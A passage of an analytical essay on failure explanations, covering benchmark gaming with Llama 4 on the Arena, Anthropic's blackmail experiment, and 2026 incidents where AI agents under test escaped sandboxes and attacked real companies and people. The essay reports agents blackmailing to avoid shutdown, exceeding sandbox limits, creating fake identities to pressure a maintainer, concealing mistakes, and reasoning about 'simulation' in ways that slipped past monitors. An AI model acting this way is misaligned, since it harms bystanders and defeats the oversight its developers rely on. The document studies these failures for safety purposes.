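But a developer that can test 27 variants has an advantage over one that enters a single model, even if the whole gain is real. The model that voters prefer also isn't necessarily the most useful one, as OpenAI had found with GPT-4o that same month.

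The researchers also tried the method on the Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. The researchers' point was that a maker allowed to discard the lower score can use that noise to get a better rank. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but one pair is too little evidence to say how much Meta's 27 variants differed.

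### Three ways to a flattering score

Meta's critics often ran together three practices that all produce a high score. A retest can tell them apart:

| Practice | What raises the score | What a retest would find |
|---|---|---|
| Developing against a test | The model learns what this test rewards | The same model does less well on other tests |
| Reporting the best of many tries | Luck, plus any real differences between the tries | The luck disappears when new people judge the same model |
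| Submitting a different system | Customers do not get the model that earned the score | The released model scores lower on the same test |

Developing a model against a test is ordinary engineering, and it does no harm if the test is similar enough to actual use. Reporting the best of many tries is misleading mainly when the developer hides how many there were. Readers of the score are then missing the unselected results, just as the managers who discussed Challenger's O-rings were missing the data from flights without O-ring damage. Submitting a different system is the most serious of the three practices, because no statistical correction can turn one model's score into another's.

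Meta certainly did the last of these, by its own description of the chat version. Luck in choosing among variants could not explain the fall to 32nd place. In the Cohere experiment, a gap of 38 points spanned nine models, so 30 places might correspond to more than 100 points. This estimate is rough because scores may be spaced differently near the top, but it is far more than 13. Meta probably also developed the chat version against the Arena, given how LMArena described that version. It is reasonable to guess that Meta then picked the highest scorer of the 27, but only Meta or Arena could confirm this.

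### New rules and newer models

Arena has since closed the gap that Meta used. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a maker that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can be tested again. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still included a sentence letting makers of public models choose the system prompt, which can change a model's behaviour considerably. The current version omits that sentence.

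Arena began marking some scores as "preliminary" on 18 September 2025 to deal with lucky results, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark applies to any model that its maker tested anonymously before release, and stays until enough new votes come in. This rule is broader than the one Arena had promised, which covered only makers that tested more than ten models in parallel. It is also vaguer, because the promise specified 2,000 new votes.

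Makers may still test many variants in private. Arena sends the results only to the maker, and its policy doesn't require either of them to publish the number of variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, perhaps three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena may also have become less open with its data. In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, while the current policy mentions only "a fraction of the data". That phrase may cover conversations as well as votes, so the earlier promise could still hold.

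Meta reorganized its AI work after Llama 4 and released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. This time it gave an outside tester early access. Artificial Analysis scored the model at 52 on its index, behind only the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also acknowledged Muse Spark lagged in coding and long autonomous tasks. That July, its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, ranked sixth on the Arena's text leaderboard with 1,490 points, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

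These are better grounds for confidence than the score of 1417 was, because Meta did not run the tests and it published some unflattering results. But Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights. LMArena could check the Llama 4 claim because Maverick was free to download, and Meta could not change the copies people already had. Outsiders can test only the version of Muse Spark that Meta is serving at the time, so they depend more on Meta's word that it is the version that earned the score.

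## The blackmail tests of 2025 and the real intrusions of 2026

Meta's leaderboard score made Llama 4 look better than the model people could download. Staged safety tests draw the opposite complaint, that they make models look worse than they are. When a model does something alarming in a situation researchers invented, sceptics reply that the test was artificial. This is the relevance defence applied to an experiment, and it implies that the failure will not appear outside the test. That prediction could be checked against real events in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, acted against real companies and people.

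### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. Each model had a goal to pursue and could send messages without approval. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models emailed him threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

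Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In adapted versions of the test, Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12 per cent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 9 per cent. Blackmail almost disappeared when nobody planned to replace the model and its goal did not conflict with the company's.

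The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. If the model had been playing along with an obvious story, it would probably have blackmailed him more often when it recognized the story.

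But those runs were grouped by what the model itself wrote. Whatever led it to write "this is real" in some of them may also have made blackmail more likely, without one causing the other. To test for causation, researchers have to change the evidence the model is given and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic and AISI both did this in 2026.

### The case against staged scenarios

Lynch and colleagues conceded at the outset that they had seen no such behaviour in real use, that their scenario left the model few options besides failing at its goal and doing harm, and that it put the important facts close together. Stories usually make use of the details they draw attention to, so a model trained on a great many stories may treat an affair revealed in the inbox as something it is meant to use.

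When researchers adapt a scenario until a model misbehaves, they learn that it can misbehave, but the rate they measure depends on how they adapted the scenario, much as Meta's best score could depend on having 27 variants to choose from. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI incidents by two Georgetown University researchers with an interest in criminology, gives the same caution about rates from constructed scenarios, citing a later paper by Lynch and colleagues.

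In July 2025 Summerfield and colleagues at AISI published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Psychologists had reported striking anecdotes of signing chimpanzees, but Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and concluded that Nim was largely copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argued that AI researchers were similarly reading human motives into behaviour, relying on anecdotes and working without a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They asked for explicit hypotheses, control conditions and more care with words that imply a mind.

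The usual reply is that a staged test, like a crash test, looks for possible failures and doesn't have to resemble an average day. That seems right. If a developer claims that its model would never blackmail anyone, one good counterexample disproves the claim, however many scenarios the researchers tried first. But an office manager who read the 96 per cent figure in 2025 would still have learned almost nothing about how often an email assistant would threaten the staff.

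### OpenAI's missed signals and partial fix

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked as agents, taking many steps without human direction, on computers meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards used in its customers' models to measure the tested models' full ability.

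The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI had never planned to release, was behind most of the attack.

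OpenAI's own record shows several occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents carried on and knocked out a shared internal service on 4 July |
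| 5 and 6 July | Staff took the service offline, blocked the known routes and revoked credentials | Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board and internet access |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the test and, on 20 July, linked it to the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". "Should have" fits the facts better, because on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, responders had already traced the activity to the test and identified the message board. But the people leading the response on 5 July did not know about these findings, just as the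 managers who launched Challenger did not know what Thiokol's engineers had first advised.

The early July fix removed the routes the agents had used. But the same kind of agents kept working on the same kind of tasks, with nobody monitoring their reasoning, and they found other routes within about a day. The fix failed the simplest check of a redemption defence, because the failure recurred under the conditions that first produced it.

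The technical report also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" involving a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which it lists as impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. The exact sequence of events in July may never recur, but the conditions behind it were common. Impossible tasks look fairly ordinary in OpenAI's figures, which show that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The note-leaving also began outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in a training exercise needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and left a note asking other agents for it.

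OpenAI has a stronger argument about its customers. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason to think ordinary users faced much less risk. But it doesn't reassure Hugging Face, which was affected as a bystander to a test, not as a customer using ChatGPT.

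OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", locked away the research model and paused a type of training for models it meant to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company had delayed the release of Astra. It now requires automated monitoring of capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also rewards models in training for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken.

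Staff must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the failure more directly than the monitoring does. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but in June an alert came two weeks before the breach and people let the run continue.

OpenAI also let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. On either account, nobody from outside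 examined what happened to the warning in late May.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic had been running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 runs. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises had left the models with internet access, even though their prompts stated that they had none.

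Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's systems after losing contact with its assigned target.

Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the software that runs a model during a test. It reasoned that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it had wrongly told them they were offline. The internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself once it recognized a real company, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be responding better.

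The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, and none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why they kept going as signs accumulated that the target was real. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then went back to reasoning that everything was simulated.

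In September Anthropic withdrew its explanation. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only basis was what Claude had written. Its researchers had since shown Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the model judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly done so for about 1 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the model had been reckless about possible harm.

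July's sign of progress, which had rested on a single run, also proved weak. When the researchers replayed the internal model from the point where it had recognized the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original run was apparently lucky.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This scan is a much better basis for reassurance than the July search, though it relied on Claude to review the transcripts that looked suspicious.

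By then Anthropic had described how it changed its procedures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and elsewhere. It hardened its test environments, added monitors that can block an action as it happens, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent review. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. One check now combines a hacking exercise, mixed signals about what is real, and a task with no permitted solution, which none did before.

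### The institute's ten runs

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what a capable attacker might achieve. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When it was challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

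Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The nine bad runs may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to misbehave.

The institute's rate of one run in 12 is also far higher than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Much of the gap probably arises because AISI's agents all had open internet access and a hard task, while most of the runs Anthropic searched presumably never reached the internet. Neither figure measures how often a model misbehaves when it gets the chance in normal use.

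AISI acknowledged that an error in some prompts had left agents with no permitted way to finish, and that nobody had told them not to deceive people. It said this "does not fully explain the behaviours", because some agents with workable instructions did the same. It also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider. This resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, except that AISI had never seen agents target real people before, so it was relying on an old judgement rather than overlooking known damage.

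AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. The institute is also introducing live monitoring and checking that every task has a permitted solution.

Anthropic's first public comment focused on the testing rather than the model. The company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic later shared findings with AISI's researchers as they studied the model's behaviour, and published its own analysis of the incident.

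### Telling the model that its target is real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI with a simulator without internet access, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

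In long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was off limits and would harm real people. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, so the true rate under those conditions is very likely above 86 per cent. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attacks fell to 3 in 25.

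Anthropic's replays of its own incident at first look inconsistent with this. Weaker hints that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions there as well. But one blunt line, stating that the host was live on the public internet, stopped it from uploading the package by the original route every time. (In 22 per cent of replays it went looking for a simulated route instead.)

The position of the line may explain the difference. Anthropic put it directly before the model's next action, whereas AISI's additions were in a long summary alongside the model's earlier plans. In a separate experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, and 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

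Whether Opus 4.7 had permission affected its behavior more than whether the company was real. It had recognized in its reasoning that the company was real and attacked it anyway. In replays, it accessed the company's site about two-thirds of the time, and further proof that the business existed made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut that rate to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Evaluators who want a model to leave outsiders alone should therefore tell it so, rather than expect it to infer this from evidence that the outsiders are real.

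### What a model's talk of simulation is worth

In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it wrote that it was in a test. In 2026, models seemed to behave worse when they treated a situation as fake. Anthropic simulated its hacking incidents, and in every run where a model did serious harm, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning.

The two results are compatible because the models were drawing different conclusions. Models tended to behave well when they concluded that someone was checking their behaviour, and badly when they concluded that nobody in the scenario was real. A staged test can therefore make a model look safer than it is or, if the model has correctly worked out that its victims don't exist, more dangerous than it is.

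Both problems affect the attempts to find out whether newer models are better:

| Model | Anthropic's simulation: runs with a severely harmful action | AISI's simulation: runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |

Mythos 5 did much worse than the other Claude models tested in both simulations. The results for Opus 5 differed widely between the two, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Quoting one of these percentages as a property of the model repeats the mistake people made with the 96 per cent figure.

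Even the improvement they agree on is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of its conduct, in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results.

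Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real, and advise against throwing out every run in which a model mentions a simulation. This is mainly because models have written the same thing about real people. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. At that rate, a million tasks would include 7,600 in which a model might treat its surroundings as pretend.

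Such statements can also mislead monitors meant to catch misbehaviour. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning, which contained the excuse, was removed.

The attacks were outside the assigned task even in the simulation, which is a reason for concern even if the model correctly identified the server as fake. The concern is weaker because breaking into a fake server harms nobody, and Anthropic is cautious about its own simulations for this reason. Evaluators can also check whether the model had good grounds for believing it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the answer that the maintainer was not. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos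 5 cited a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants, and in 12 per cent it cited the date, 2026, which was correct.

A model that argues badly that a situation is fake should be judged more harshly than one that argues it well. AISI's researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" (their quotation marks). They hypothesise that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training. Their study also includes the comparison conditions that *Lessons from a Chimp* had called for a year earlier.

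### How far the intrusions answer the critics

The intrusions refute the broad version of the artificiality defence, the claim that models harm people only in stories written to make them do it. One agent invented identities to wear down a real volunteer software maintainer, which nobody at AISI had scripted, and other agents entered the systems of real companies.

These incidents do not vindicate the blackmail scenario, because no agent threatened anyone to avoid being shut down and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's fourth incident is almost the reverse of the Kyle Johnson story. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit because the task was now impossible. A fault in Anthropic's software kept it running. It tried to quit seven more times and, between attempts, broke into a stranger's machine. A working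 way to stop would probably have prevented the harm.

The incidents also took place during unusual tests, in which the models were instructed to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where its filters would add protection. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned*, the company later described the incidents as a "failure of operational security" and conceded that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

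Some later evidence comes from ordinary tasks rather than hacking exercises. In Anthropic's simulations of software work, Mythos 5 tried to escape its permitted environment in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an investigation in which the research group Transluce found that agents on routine data-gathering tasks had probed public websites for weaknesses on three occasions in May and June 2026, after normal requests failed. None of the attempts succeeded, and Transluce tied two of them to OpenAI's agents.

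By September OpenAI had published notices on three incidents and nine further reports of misbehaviour. In one case, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training had written notes to themselves with instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor covering a fifth of the samples caught this six weeks later. OpenAI warns that the reports do not reflect how often such things happen. The warning is fair, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and its monitors did not cover everything.

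In the incident from Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection that most resembles the 2025 scenario, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The post was an attempt at pressure, but not blackmail. An anonymous person who had been operating the agent later came forward, so Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that the agent acted by itself.

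## What the cases share and where they differ

The claim that AI agents would misbehave only in staged tests was a prediction, and events in 2026 contradicted it. The explanations in the other seven cases also implied something people could check later. Most of the organizations gave several explanations, but the table lists only one per case.

| Failure | Explanation | What it predicted | What happened next | Who could check |
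|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot's clock error made its radar search the wrong place (1991) | Relevance: other crews did not run it that long | No battery would run long enough to lose a target | One ran for over 100 hours, and 28 soldiers died | The Army, by asking its crews |
| Drone boats and Anduril's drones failed in tests and combat (to 2025) | Redemption: tests exist to find faults | Makers would fix faults before troops relied on the machines | Fury moved on to a harder test, but Altius had already failed in combat | Pentagon testers, after losing about half their staff |
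| Tesla's Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention | Redemption: a software update | The crashes would stop | 20 similar crashes in updated cars within months | NHTSA, with data from Tesla |
| A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman (2023) | Relevance: an edge case | No repeat for at least 10 million miles or so | Never tested, because driverless service did not resume | California's DMV and NHTSA |
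| Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses (2025) | Redemption: a software update | No violations after 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came later, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 | A school district, NHTSA and the NTSB |
| GPT-4o flattered its users (2025) | Redemption: withdrawal and new tests | Later models would flatter less | GPT-5 scored better, but OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers | Mainly OpenAI |
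| Meta advertised a score that the released Llama 4 had not earned (2025) | Interpretive: the label read "experimental" | The released model would perform about as well | It came 32nd | LMArena, because the model was free to download |
| Models blackmailed a fictional executive (2025) | Relevance: it was just a test | No such harm outside invented scenarios | Agents attacked real companies and people, though not to avoid shutdown | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, with some outside reviewers |

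None of these predictions came fully true. That is weak evidence about explanations in general, because the eight cases were chosen for their publicity. These failures are well known partly because the trouble continued, whereas a fix that works seldom gets a second news story. The cases therefore can't show how often an organization is right when it says it has fixed a problem. The same organizations also had some successes. The upgraded Patriot stopped at least eight of nine Iraqi missiles in 2003, and NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's remote-driving feature partly because of software updates.

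Knowing how a case ended also makes it hard to judge the people who had to decide beforehand. In a 1988 experiment, Baron and Hershey found that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. In a replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, participants also tended to see a decision as closer to the norm if it had turned out well, which explained about 15 per cent of the variance in the bias. A fairer test is what people knew at the time and what they could have checked with little effort. By that standard the Patriot office did worst, since it had the Israeli figure and needed only to multiply it and telephone some crews. OpenAI's staff had a harder decision in April 2025, because their testers reported only a vague unease.

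### The same harm from another cause

Several remedies removed one cause of a failure but left others that led to the same harm. After Waymo corrected the calculation that had sent its cars past school buses, a remote agent's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus again. OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used to reach the internet, but the agents found new ones within about a day.

Whether the later event counts as a repeat depends on who is counting. Ananny and Hudson (*Oops?*, 2025), introducing a collection of essays on technological errors, point out that after a repair, somebody has to decide whether a new error is similar enough to the old one to reopen the question. An engineer who sorts incidents by cause would call the remote agent's mistake a new problem, which is the more useful way to decide what to repair next. A school district that counts passed buses would call it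 number 21 or 22, and that count is a better guide to whether children are safe.

The cases differ in how long people waited for new evidence. OpenAI's July fix failed within a day or so, and Waymo's first recorded violation in 2026 came about eight weeks after its update had reached every car. NHTSA's recall query on Autopilot was still open after two years. People can learn quickly whether a fix works if the fault can recur daily and someone outside the company sees it when it does.

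### Lucky escapes

Confidence may be misplaced partly because people learn too little from failures that happen to hurt nobody. Researchers call an event a near miss if it could well have ended in disaster but chance prevented it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and significantly worse after the failure.

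In a second set of studies, students ran a simulated vehicle day by day, with a payoff scheme and estimates of possible wheel damage. All of them saw data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They did not necessarily think failure was less likely, but the same probability seemed to worry them less.

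Surviving a risk should sometimes make a person less worried, so it is worth working out when. Imagine a shortcut that is equally likely to be fairly safe or dangerous. The percentages are invented:

| Result of using it once | Chance if fairly safe | Chance if dangerous | Estimated risk of disaster next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trouble | 94% | 40% | 7% |
| Near miss | 4% | 40% | 18% |
| Disaster | 2% | 20% | 18% |

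Before anyone tries the shortcut, the estimated risk is 11 per cent, halfway between 2 and 20. An uneventful use lowers it to 7 per cent, so some reassurance is reasonable. A near miss raises it to 18 per cent, as much as a disaster would, because both are ten times as likely if the shortcut is dangerous. Someone who counts a near miss as "no disaster" therefore lowers the estimate when they should raise it.

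Experts seem to share the habit. In a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, which Newswise summarized, members of the public and professional risk experts chose how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, those who had experienced a near miss bought less, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

What people notice about a near miss affects how they respond to it, however. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a hurricane experiment in which one group was told about a near miss without bad consequences, a second about one with conspicuous bad consequences, and a third nothing. The first group was the least likely to take protective measures, apparently because the harmless escape had made its members more optimistic. The abstract of a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, reproduced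 in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), links the extra risk-taking to people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost occurred have more reason to take precautions.

These experiments tested individuals making choices on paper or on a screen, but an organization has safety staff and written procedures that might correct a bad choice. So Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined the safety records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They concluded that airlines were missing chances to learn from less obvious near misses, such as false alarms and faults in cockpit displays. But according to Newswise, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights, and hardly any of those errors lead to an accident. Airlines can't treat every error as an emergency, so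 they have to choose which ones to investigate. Managers can influence that choice. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study of NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010 found that the agency recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project.

Near misses help explain some of the eight cases. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert led responders to the agents' message board, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI kept giving its agents open internet access because it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models. But near misses cannot explain Tesla's confidence in Autopilot, which had been involved in at least 13 fatal crashes, or Cruise's confidence after its car severely injured someone.

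Waymo even went against the pattern by recalling its software because its cars had passed buses, though they had not hit a child. Television had shown children getting off a bus as a Waymo car drove around it, which made the possible harm very easy to see. NHTSA had also opened an investigation, so Waymo did not decide entirely on its own how serious the near miss had been.

### How companies answer in public

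Studies of many failures might show whether these eight organizations responded unusually. In *"Rogue machines" and crisis communication*, Prahl and Goh (2021) examined 23 AI failures, what each company said afterwards and how the media covered it. They found that several standard crisis-response strategies can be effective. They judged effectiveness by how people responded and whether the crisis eased, so a false explanation could count as effective. Cruise's statement that its car had come to a "complete stop" might have looked effective until the public learned that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

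*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that counts responses instead of judging them. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 entries. Existing lists of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover many of the responses, so the researchers added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and "Avoidance & Denial".

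| Database | Labels assigned | Labels in the four added categories |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 1,556 (36.9%) |
| AIAAIC | 4,500 | 1,670 (37.1%) |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 15,276 | 6,403 (41.9%) |

Depending on the database, between 76.9 and 80.5 per cent of the classified entries had at least one label from the four added categories. These categories include product restrictions and lawsuits, and the labels also cover actions by regulators and courts, so the percentages do not measure the share of companies that denied a problem. The average entry received about three and a half labels, so news reports usually describe a mixture of responses, much as Downer found several defences in the same accounts of Fukushima.

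Popchanovska and colleagues write that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and the public need. They draw on a theory by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs, which sorts responses into denying a crisis, playing it down, and making amends. These categories reflect how much responsibility a company accepts, and a company can decline responsibility honestly. Cruise was right that a human driver had hit the woman first, but it left out the dragging, which regulators most needed to know about. The researchers recorded what news reports described and did not check whether anyone had carried out the promised actions or whether they had worked. Their counts show that organizations respond in many ways besides changing the system, but not how often the explanations were right.

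### Are AI laboratories normalizing deviance?

Barkett and colleagues think the trouble at AI companies goes deeper than a few poor decisions. They compare the companies with the organizations behind the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They believe that each accident mostly showed one mechanism, and that these mechanisms now operate together in the leading AI laboratories.

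The laboratories compete with one another and the United States competes with China, which discourages safety tests that might delay a release. OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update fits this account, because the testers who felt uneasy had to justify a delay. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, people feel reassured and judge the next one by a more relaxed standard.

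Boeing's case shows the limits of such reassurance. The 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down, and Boeing told regulators that the software's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the airliner. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the airliner's version differed in key ways, and that Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences.

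The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees the same habit in AI products that read emails or web pages, in which an attacker can hide instructions for the model. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by Willison, quotes his complaint that companies gradually drop human checks on these products because "it worked last time". A product that no attacker has targeted yet will have an excellent record but may still be easy to attack.

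The third mechanism is that warnings fail to reach decision-makers, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Finally, outside oversight is weak. The laboratories write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide how to act on the results. Barkett and colleagues add that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models largely by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

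All four mechanisms have at least one plausible example, but this doesn't prove that deviance is becoming normal. The researchers concede that their evidence also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say such cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found signs of normalization in every industry. If normalization is that common, many organizations must show signs of it without suffering a catastrophe.

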